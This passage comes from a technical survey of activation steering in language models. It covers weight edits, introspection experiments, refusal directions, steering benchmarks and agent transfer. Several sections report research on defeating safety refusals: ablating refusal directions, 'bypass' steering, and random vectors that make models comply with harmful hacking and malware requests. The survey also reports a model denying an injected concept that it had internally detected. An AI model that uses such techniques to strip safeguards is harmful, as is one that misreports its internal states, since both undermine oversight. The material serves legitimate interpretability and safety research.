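*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) separates when to steer from how to steer. Its method computes a scaling factor from the context at each layer and multiplies the steering by it. If the aim is to prevent toxic text, the factor is large when the activations show signs of toxicity and small otherwise. The method works with any steering technique because it changes only the strength.

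The strength can also depend on the activation through a weighted sum:

h′ = h + (s · h + b)v

The vector s determines which activations get a strong push, and the number b is a constant push that all of them get. The formula reduces to addition when s is zero and b = α, and to directional ablation when s = −v and b = 0. Ablation pushes a very formal activation hard and doesn't change one with no formality in it.

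### Edits to weights that amount to steering

Changing the weights can also produce this kind of push, as when GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment at MIT and presented it in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* as an early sign that language models will optimise the weights of other networks by reasoning about them.

On 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions, Qwen repeated itself until it reached the 32,768-token limit without giving an answer. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains how Astra fixed this. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one with productive reasoning and the other with a looping version of it. It then ran them through Qwen and took the difference in means to get a "loop direction" u.

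Astra then changed two of Qwen's MLP layers. The last step in an MLP layer is a table of weights, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of the table's columns:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The columns w₁, w₂ and so on are fixed, while the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on depend on the text. Astra replaced columns by the rule

w′ = w − α(u · w)u

With α = 1, this is the formula for directional ablation, applied to a column of weights instead of an activation. If Astra edits every column this way, the layer can no longer write anything along u, whatever the text. With α = 6, a column that used to write 1 unit along u now writes −5, so it pushes the model away from looping.

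The edit counts as steering because it changes each edited column only by a multiple of u, and so adds only a multiple of u to the residual stream while the model runs. That multiple depends on the a's, which the layer computes from the current text.

Astra tested its edits on practice problems, where the original Qwen solved about 9%.

| Columns edited in each of the two layers | α | Problems solved |
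|---|---|---|
| none | – | about 9% |
| all | 1 | 33% |
| all | 2 | 43% |
| all | 3 | 48% |
| the 64 that write most along u in looping text | 6 | 55% |

Qwen solved only 12.5% of the problems when a random direction replaced u, so the effect depends on u. Reversing the direction worked better than removing it, perhaps because the layers Astra didn't edit still write along u. The final edit, in the last row of the table, changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%.

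ZhiW, writing with Brandon Hsu, Tianhao Wang and Mikhail Belkin, confirmed the equivalence by using it to improve on Astra's edit. They kept Astra's direction and trained a "sensing vector", the s in the formula above, to set the strength of the push. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output would have. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for the right columns with a standard optimisation that takes minutes, and found a smaller gap between the two sources of text. His version scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with Astra's direction and 47.8% with one from Qwen's own text.

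The edit removed an obstacle to an ability Qwen already had, rather than teaching it mathematics. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) cites a control from the original experiment, in which Astra's best edit raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent test in which the unedited Qwen scored 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode switched off.

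### Do models notice an injected concept?

Nothing in the text reveals that a vector has been added to the residual stream, but the later layers could still detect that the activations don't fit the context. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by adding concept vectors to the activations of several models and examining how this affected their reports about their own states. Some models detected a concept and named it correctly, most often Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

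*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the test on open-weight models, mainly Gemma3-27B, with 500 concepts such as bread, justice and orchids. The researchers tell the model that they may inject a thought, add a concept's vector partway through its layers in some trials, and ask whether it detects an injected thought. With their standard prompt, the model never reported an injection when there was none. Its detection rate for real injections varied widely between concepts. The rate was at least 32% for 242 concepts and lower for the other 258.

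Adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so it is less surprising that the model names the concept than that it reports an injection. But it could also say "yes" to an injection simply because some concept vectors happen to point towards agreement. If so, reversing such a vector should produce a "no". The researchers tested this on 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, steering in both directions along the difference between the two vectors. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. A bias towards "yes" along one direction can't fully explain that, although it may contribute.

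The ability to detect an injection comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma3-27B produced reports of an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, a model whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training, false alarms fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

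The same training may also teach models to deny having any inner states. At a low steering strength, ablating Gemma3-27B's refusal direction raised its detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports a similar result for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which denied that anyone had injected a concept even though its residual stream carried clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about AI introspection, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

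A model can notice that something is odd without knowing that someone has changed its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models could not reliably tell such a change from a manipulation of the input text, and concluded that they detect anomalies in general. This fits with the Gemma results, which show that the model responds to an injection but not that it can tell where the oddity comes from.

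Shiller (*LLM Introspection*, 2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models in December and found the evidence "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are closed models, and only the companies that run them can add vectors to their activations.

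## Does each concept have one direction?

Adding a "formal" vector can make a model write formally, but this doesn't prove that the model represents formality as that one direction. The model might use several directions, or a shape that no single direction describes, and the vector might produce formal text through some other mechanism.

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) considered the linear representation hypothesis well supported in its weak form, which covers only some concepts. Smith considered the strong form, which covers all or nearly all concepts, much more speculative, because finding directions for many concepts doesn't show that the rest have them too.

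### The case for directions

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists concepts for which researchers have found a direction, such as plurals, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. For sentiment and political leaning, researchers could read the concept with linear probes and change it by adding vectors.

Sometimes researchers find a concept's direction only after they describe the concept in the right way. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes that classified pieces as black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead classified pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, so the model did represent the board along directions.

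If concepts combine by addition, adding the vectors of two concepts should also steer a model towards both at once. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) steers towards several concepts by summing their vectors and scaling the result to length 1. Its model is a favourable case, because the developers trained it with an explicit direction for each concept, and it uses these directions to make its predictions. Hewitt cites two studies that found it hard to steer ordinary models towards several concepts reliably, although both also offer ways to improve this.

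Some knowledge doesn't seem to have a direction. Jack Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that a linear map leads from a country to its capital, but not from a company to its chief executive. The difference seems to depend on how often the two names occur together in the training text. The theory also has a gap that nobody has filled yet. Lee and colleagues point out that the mathematical arguments for why training should produce directions cover only the last layer, while in experiments the directions are clearest and steering works best in the middle layers.

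### One vector for four tasks

Exceptions like these count against the strong form, but Hewitt thinks the best-known ones were easy to dismiss. Some came from small recurrent networks, an older design, and others involved shapes that a linear probe could still read. Hewitt therefore looked for exceptions in common language models with common steering goals. The experiments test two properties that Chris Olah set out, that scaling a concept's direction changes its intensity and that adding directions combines their concepts.

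In one experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding v at each strength steers the model for a different task alone. One of the tasks was negative sentiment, for example in an answer to "Write a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop." A larger multiple of v makes the model do something unrelated, rather than making the answer more negative as we would expect if scaling the vector changed only the intensity of the sentiment.

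The other experiment shows that adding two steering vectors doesn't always combine their effects. Hewitt learned two vectors that each steer the model toward one task. Adding them together steers it toward a third task unrelated to either, rather than a combination of the two.

Both results are possible because the layers after the push are not linear. Suppose an MLP contains a unit that computes

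max(0, x + y − 1.5)

where x and y are the strengths of two vectors. Either vector alone, at strength 1, gives 0. Both together give 0.5, so the unit responds only to the sum, and whatever it writes to the residual stream may be unrelated to either vector. A few such units can also single out one range of strengths. With s as the strength of a single vector, the combination

max(0, s − 1) − 2 max(0, s − 2) + max(0, s − 3)

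is 0 up to s = 1, rises to 1 at s = 2, and is 0 again from s = 3 onwards.

One could object that gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for anything that produces the desired text, so it may find activations that the model never reaches on ordinary text. In that case, the experiments would show what someone can force a model to do, not how it represents concepts. Hsu and colleagues' test of ReFT gives this objection some support, since ReFT's learned vectors steered well but detected the concept poorly.

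Hewitt replies that there is no reason to consider the alternatives more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd, and learned vectors steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt accepts that a formal definition of "natural" may exist that excludes these counterexamples, but argues that anyone who relies on the distinction should provide one and show that it does.

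The point about better steering is weak, because a vector trained to produce certain text should be good at producing it, however the model represents the concept. The experiments also show only that such vectors exist, not that a difference in means would behave the same way. But their existence is enough to rule out the general principle that a direction keeps its meaning at every strength and when added to any other vector. Hewitt agrees that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to relying on linearity without testing it. Someone who tests a steering vector at one strength therefore learns little about what it will do at twice that strength or together with another vector.

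### How many directions control refusal?

Refusal has been the main test case since Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that one direction controls it. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues asked how many directions it takes to control refusal reliably. Their method replaces the single steering vector with a subspace, which contains every vector that can be made by adding multiples of k directions. The subspace is a line when k is 1 and a plane when k is 2. Addition pushes the activation along all k directions, each with its own strength, and ablation removes the part of the activation in the subspace.

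Let S(k) be the share of answers that change as intended and are still coherent. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if control improves up to t directions and then levels off:

S(1) ≤ S(2) ≤ … ≤ S(t) ≈ S(t + 1) ≈ …

This has to hold for both addition and ablation.

Wang and colleagues studied two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Safety refusal is the response that safety training produces to a harmful request. General refusal covers everything else, as when a model has been told to turn down every request and then declines to compare nuclear fission with fusion. For each kind, they collected 200 contrasting pairs and extracted one, two, three or five directions with three methods:

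- PCA in its standard form.
- Singular value decomposition, which works like PCA but doesn't subtract the average difference first.
- K-means, which sorts the differences into k groups and averages each group. With k = 1, this is difference in means.

They tested addition on 50 harmless requests and ablation on four sets of 50 prompts that combined harmful or harmless requests with different instructions to refuse. Another language model judged the answers.

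One direction was enough to control safety refusal in both models, and adding more helped little. However, different directions could each do this. All three methods gave effective control of Qwen, and all but PCA did so for Llama, perhaps because PCA's step of subtracting the average difference removed much of the signal.

General refusal, by contrast, was hard to remove. In Llama, adding more directions stopped helping after about three, and ablating even five had little effect on refusal in any of the four sets. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also damaged the text. Removing the directions for safety refusal barely affected a model that had been told to refuse everything. A model can therefore produce the same words, "I cannot assist with that", through different internal processes.

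Part of this contrast may come from how Wang and colleagues extracted the directions. They read the activation for safety refusal at the end of the request, before the model answered, but for general refusal they read it at the end of a finished answer. Ye and colleagues had found that finished answers give much worse vectors than the last token of the prompt, so general refusal may have a simpler structure that this method missed. Two models and one behaviour are also too few to establish a general rule about how many directions a concept needs.

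That several directions work for safety refusal agrees with an earlier study. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for whole regions of directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found what they call concept cones. Starting from a few perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on, a cone contains every mixture

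λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …

in which no λ is negative. Negative values are excluded because they would push against refusal instead of towards it.

Cones with up to five dimensions turned up in every model tested. The test for each cone sampled 256 directions from it and measured how well each one controlled refusal. The weakest samples controlled refusal less well as the number of dimensions grew, but the decline was smaller in the larger Qwen models, which have longer activation vectors and so more room for separate directions.

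These directions could still be different ways of triggering the same mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations in later layers also had a smaller component along the other. Later layers compute their updates from what is left in the residual stream, so removing one direction can change how much they add along another.

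The researchers therefore set a stricter test, in which ablating either of two directions must leave the other's presence unchanged at every layer. Several directions still passed and controlled refusal better than random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that they belong to partly separate mechanisms. Certain input text could also weaken one of these directions, so it doesn't exist only when researchers edit activations. But the search used the same target answers for every direction, and each new direction controlled refusal less strongly than the one before.

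Arditi's result therefore still holds in part. One direction can be enough to control safety refusal without being the only direction that does so.

### Circles and spokes

With refusal, the question is how many directions control one behaviour. Other concepts have several values that stand in a fixed relation to each other, such as the days of the week, and a line may have the wrong shape for them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar features of sparse autoencoders and looked at the shape each group formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model, the seven days form a circle in calendar order. With the days numbered d = 0 to 6, their positions are roughly

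(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Engels and colleagues count a representation as truly multi-dimensional only if it can't be split into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude don't qualify, because they are separate quantities that describe the same place. Dog breeds don't qualify either, because each breed can have its own direction that is active only when the others are not. A circle can't be split in either way, because its coordinates depend on each other.

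To see whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. Then they moved the activation from one day's point on the circle to another's and replaced everything outside the circle with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 problems, so finding a structure in a model doesn't show that the model can use it.

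Engels and colleagues also suspected that the circle represents time continuously, because "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday than "Monday" does. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), using Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, the output changed very little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model were switching between seven separate states. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute or less, while a push of the same size outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

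When a prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre, rather than to a point between them. When both days were equally likely, it moved inwards by 21% to 27%. This looks much like intensity as scaling, which Olah also illustrated with an uncertain Monday. So each day behaves rather like its own direction, although all seven share one plane.

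Gupta and colleagues warn that weekdays may be unusually prone to this because they come in seven fixed values. Colours, for example, might be continuous. But a smooth curve through a few points is not enough evidence that the points in between represent anything in the model.

### Subspaces and cylinders

Several papers from 2026 propose replacing the single direction with something larger. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) still treats an activation as a sum of concepts, so that "Paris" might be France plus capital cities plus art, but allows some of the terms to have several dimensions. It also notes that ordinary directions can produce curved shapes if the strengths of several concepts rise and fall together, so a curve in the activations is not always evidence against directions.

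*MAxBench* (2026) tests representations of concepts with many values and favours affine subspaces, which are lines, planes or larger flat spaces that need not pass through zero. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions. Steering can then move an activation towards a region's centre to bring in a broad concept, or within the region to make finer changes.

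*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) steers with subspaces and combines them using operations such as AND and NOT. In tests on three concepts, this matched or beat vector addition at layers where the concept had several dimensions, and it produced far fewer broken outputs. AND gave more meaningful results when the two subspaces overlapped, and suppressing one concept while keeping another worked well when they overlapped little. This helps explain why adding two vectors sometimes fails, since the result depends on how the concepts are arranged relative to each other.

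The same vector may also work for one text and fail for another. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that a vector steers better when the example pairs used to build it all differ in similar directions. It concluded that steering is unreliable when a behaviour has no coherent direction. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, think that results would vary even with a good vector. They still assume that every concept has a direction, but not that the directions of unrelated concepts are at right angles, since a model has more concepts than dimensions.

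Gao and colleagues describe a cylinder for one particular text. Its central axis is the difference between the text's activation and the activation of a version that expresses the concept. Suppose this difference is (3, 4, 0) for a text we want to make formal. A steering vector averaged over many other texts might instead be (3, 4, 1) or (3, 4, −1). Both vectors push equally far along the axis and are 11 degrees away from it, so a theory based only on the angle predicts the same result for both. According to Gao and colleagues, the sideways part also matters, because one sideways push may reinforce the concept, while the opposite push strengthens competing concepts and delays or blocks it.

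Gao and colleagues prove that you can't tell from the difference vector which sideways pushes help. When there are more concepts than dimensions, many mixtures of concepts add up to the same difference vector, and a push that helps with one mixture can hurt with another.

They tested the idea with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vectors, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. They also found that pairs of texts with similar axes did not start to express the concept at similar strengths (the correlation was −0.03). The theory predicts this, but so would many other explanations, including noise. The evidence that sideways pushes matter is stronger than the evidence for a cylinder. The theory is also hard to use, because finding the axis for a text requires a version of it that already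 expresses the concept.

### What "the direction for X" means

Successful steering can't settle which of these pictures is right, because different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof for small pushes. Let J be the table that says how much each output score changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. Adding αv then changes the scores by about αJv. If the later layers ignore some direction u, so that Ju = 0, then

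J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

The vectors v and v + u point in different directions but steer the model identically, as would v plus any multiple of u. Testing the model's output therefore can't reveal which of these directions is the one the model itself uses to represent the concept.

Their experiments are less convincing. For five traits in two models, they compared a difference in means with a principal component. The two vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the outputs they produced scored about the same. But they compared the two steered outputs with each other, and two vectors that barely steer would also give similar scores. This could explain why vectors that point partly in opposite directions seemed to have the same effect.

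In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If a vector for a concept captures the model's own representation, the matching feature should be prominent in it. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which is no better than chance. The autoencoder's features may not be the model's own units either, so the result shows only that two common ways of finding a concept's direction disagree.

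Despite these problems, researchers often assume the hypothesis instead of testing it. Lee and colleagues counted 447 papers that used its name in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and many cited it to justify linear methods. The weak form, which covers only "some" concepts, is also nearly impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a counterexample isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers name the model, layer, concept and data for every claim, and state whether they mean that a linear probe can read the concept there or that the model uses it to produce its output.

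Read this way, "the direction for X" is a vector that has controlled X under tested conditions. For example, adding "the refusal direction" of Llama-3.1-8B makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppresses safety refusals, at the layers and strengths researchers tried. Other vectors can have the same effects, and removing this one does little to prevent refusals when the model has been instructed to refuse everything. The model may have no single internal unit that corresponds to the word "refusal".

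## How does steering compare with prompting, and what else does it change?

A user who wants a formal letter from a chat model can ask for one in the prompt. A steering vector for formality is worth using only if it offers something the prompt doesn't, without making the rest of the letter worse. Testing this requires a score that measures both whether the concept is present and whether the rest of the answer is still good.

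### Scoring a steered answer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a scoring method that later work has kept. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, reads each steered answer and gives it three marks of 0, 1 or 2:

- Concept expression: how clearly the target concept appears, whether or not the text makes sense.
- Relevance: how closely the answer relates to the topic of the user's request, whether or not it is correct.
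- Fluency: how natural the text reads.

With C, R and F for the three marks, the score of an answer is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

If any mark is 0, the score is 0. Suppose a user asks for tips on growing tomatoes while a researcher steers the model towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

| Answer | C | R | F | Ordinary average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tips, no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
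| "Bridge bridge tomato bridge", repeated to the end | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Awkward text about the bridge with a little on tomatoes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Good tips that compare the stakes to bridge towers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second answer expresses the concept as strongly as the last one but scores zero because the text is broken. An ordinary average would give it half marks, so someone could raise a method's score just by increasing the steering strength.

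The judge's marks are good enough for averages over thousands of answers, but too rough to rely on for a single answer. Wu and colleagues had five people rate 30 steered answers each. The correlation was 0.57 between the human raters and 0.58 between the judge and the humans, so agreement was only moderate in both cases.

### Prompting wins in AxBench

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues used this score to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts from written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For prompting, another language model turned each description into an instruction to bring up the concept, and the researchers put that instruction before the user's request. For steering, they tried 14 strengths per concept on half of the requests and scored the best one on the other half.

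They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
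| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting beat every steering method. The closest was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed to learn one direction for both detection and steering. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 scored no higher on the larger model. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but one of the worst for steering.

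The line between steering and fine-tuning is somewhat arbitrary. LoReFT changes activations without changing the original weights, as steering does. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning because it trains on examples of the desired text, but others count it as steering.

### SteerScope counts the side effects

By 2026, some steering methods had overtaken prompting on AxBench. One, A-PSR, learns a vector at every layer to reproduce the effect of a prompt, and varies the vectors' strength from token to token. But AxBench's score covers only three properties of an answer, so a vector could score well and still make the model worse at arithmetic.

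In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published SteerScope, a test suite with 15 metrics. One is concept expression and three measure how well a method works in other languages and with other training examples. The remaining 11 are side effects:

- relevance and fluency
- general knowledge, language understanding, simple mathematics and exact instruction-following
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
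- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The suite combines the 11 into one number. For each metric, it takes the drop in performance caused by steering, divides it by the length of the metric's scale, and averages the results:

side effect = (1/11) × Σ (result before − result after) / length of scale

A value of 0.10 means the model's score fell by a tenth of the scale on average. The sign is reversed for metrics where lower is better, such as compliance with harmful requests.

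Yang and colleagues ran their 23 methods on the two Gemma models that Wu and colleagues had used, again with 500 concepts, although they limited the slower tests to 50. Nineteen of the methods steer activations, two use prompts and two use fine-tuning. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the better of the two prompts without causing more side effects. A-PSR came closest. At its best strength, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, while increasing side effects by 0.11 and 0.12. For most methods, increasing the strength raised both concept expression and side effects. Methods that only average or compare activations generally caused more side effects for the same increase in concept expression than methods trained on the text they should produce.

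The results for individual metrics show which ones got worse. This table gives the changes on the 0-to-2 scales for Gemma-2-9B, measured on English requests with 50 concepts.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
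| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Difference in means lost almost as much relevance as it gained in concept expression, while the prompt written for the concept lost almost none. The fixed prompt did much worse. It tells the model to mention the concept even when it is irrelevant to the question, and the model often does so at the expense of answering the question. A-PSR expressed the concept nearly as strongly as the fixed prompt, and its answers were much more relevant. Prompting's advantage therefore depends on a well-written prompt.

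The result could also depend on how the suite's metrics are weighted, since someone who cares only about mathematics would not count fluency. Yang and colleagues recalculated the side effects with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, on both models, no other method had both stronger concept expression and fewer side effects than the written prompt. When they put most of the weight on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. A user who wants stronger concept expression than the written prompt gives may still accept A-PSR's side effects.

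### Other languages, other models

Yang and colleagues also steered the models with requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concepts carried over well, and on Gemma-2-9B, HyperSteer's gain in concept expression rose slightly, from 1.25 in English to 1.32. But answer quality suffered more than in English, and HyperSteer's loss of relevance nearly doubled, from 0.44 to 0.82. On the smaller model, 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English lost more relevance in the other languages, and 9 of the 13 lost more fluency.

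One can summarise this as the share of a method's gain in the combined score that survives the change of language.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 100% | 95% |
| A-PSR | 92% | 96% |
| HyperSteer | 57% | 76% |
| RePS | 57% | 76% |
| Difference in means | 46% | 88% |

If a test measures only whether a steering vector expresses its concept, the vector may seem to work well in a new language while doing more damage there than its developer saw in English.

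It is unclear how far these results apply to current models. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and the two versions tested have only 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting and steering both improved with size. The gain in the combined score rose from 0.84 in the smaller model to 1.03 in the larger one for the written prompt, and from 0.95 to 1.18 for A-PSR. Two sizes of one model are too few to predict which method would gain more in a much larger model.

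The setup may also understate how well some methods work. The single-layer methods all steered at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% through the larger. In AxBench, difference in means scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20. Davarmanesh and colleagues' work suggests that a better choice of token would also have helped.

Both benchmarks also favour prompting by supplying a written description of every concept, which can go straight into the prompt. Steering could be more useful when people can show a concept through examples but struggle to describe it, though neither benchmark tests this.

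### Where steering has an advantage

A user can set the steering strength to any value. Someone writing a prompt can ask for "slightly formal" or "very formal" language, but can't know how far apart these are for the model or ask for the exact midpoint. Yang and colleagues consider this finer control the main reason that steering remains useful. With some methods, increasing the strength also makes the model express a concept more strongly than a written prompt does, although with more side effects.

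Weakly steering the smaller Gemma model along some concept directions raised its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. To check whether any slight disturbance to the model would have the same effect, Yang and colleagues reversed the directions. The gains disappeared or turned into losses, which suggests that they came from some connection between the concept and the skill. But nobody chose those concepts for their effect on general knowledge, and it is not clear how to find a helpful one in advance.

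In SteerScope, some steering methods beat the written prompt on single measures, though none did overall. Wu and colleagues cite a similar case from 2024, in which Adam Karvonen and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, in its code. No other method Karvonen's group tried was better at suppressing the behaviour while preserving the model's abilities. Steering suits a narrow aim like this because it is easy to check whether the vector works and what else it breaks.

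A simpler fix may work as well as steering. For example, switching off Qwen's long reasoning mode reduced looping about as much as GPT-6 Astra's edit did.

### From chat to agents

People usually choose a steering strength by trying the vector on single questions in a chat. The model may then run as an agent, which works through a task in several steps, calling tools and reading their results. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, July 2026) tested whether a strength chosen in chat has the same effect when the model runs as an agent.

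An obvious way to measure this is to divide the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at the same strength:

T = effect in the agent / effect in chat

The agent seems to amplify the steering if T is above 1 and weaken it if T is below 1. In an earlier paper, Pinto reported one such ratio per model. The July study repeated the measurement at many steering strengths and found that the ratio changes with strength.

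For example, suppose a weak push changes 2% of answers in chat and 20% in the agent. T is then 20/2 = 10, and the agent looks like a strong amplifier. If a strong push changes 95% of answers in both settings, T is 1. The vector can have an equally large effect in both settings, but it takes effect at a lower strength in the agent. The midpoint, which is the strength at which the vector reaches half of its full effect, describes this difference better than T does.

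Pinto labels the tests "induce", for producing a behaviour, and "bypass", for weakening refusal. The table shows the five combinations of model and test with reliable values for both measures. Each model has its own scale of strength, so numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Model and test | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in the agent | Lowest and highest T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 and 1.11 |
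| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 and 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 and 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 and 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 and 2.01 |

In every row, T is below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others, so testing only one strength could have led to either conclusion about any of these models. Judging by the midpoints, which are more informative, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B needed less steering as agents than in chat, while Llama needed more. Gemma-3-12B, which Pinto added later, needed 62% of its chat strength as an agent.

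The evidence that the shift can go either way comes from Llama alone, and Llama's shift is no longer clearly different from zero under a stricter rule for excluding high steering strengths. No one can yet predict the shift for a new model. Before testing Gemma-3-12B, Pinto wrongly predicted that it would need more steering as an agent. The agents were also simple, with dummy tools that returned fixed results.

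Whichever way the shift goes, the practical advice is still to test a range of strengths in the setting where the model will run. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a strength of 10 is well below the midpoint for a vector that weakens refusal in chat, but well above it in the agent. A side effect that looked tolerable in chat tests could therefore become serious when the model runs as an agent.

### Random and harmless directions weaken refusal

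Steering with a vector unrelated to safety can still affect a model's safety. SteerScope's side-effect measures include two of refusal, and other benchmarks measure only safety. Vincent Siu and colleagues presented one of these, SteeringSafety, at ICML in 2026. Yang and colleagues describe it as a test of how steering one behaviour affects others across nine aspects of safety.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with random vectors. They gave the models 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, which the models refused without steering. With the random vectors, the models complied in 1% to 13% of cases. The judge counted nonsense as safe, so incoherent answers don't inflate these rates. Someone who deliberately tries to remove refusal can make the models comply much more often.

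The first version of the study, from September 2025, gave a range of 2% to 27%. In the main tests, its vectors were 1.5 times as long as an average activation for Qwen and twice as long for Llama. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given activation, so adding a vector twice as long as the activation makes the activation √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 times as long and turns it by about 63 degrees. At this strength, Llama 3 8B complied with 17% of the requests overall and 27% of those about hacking and malware.

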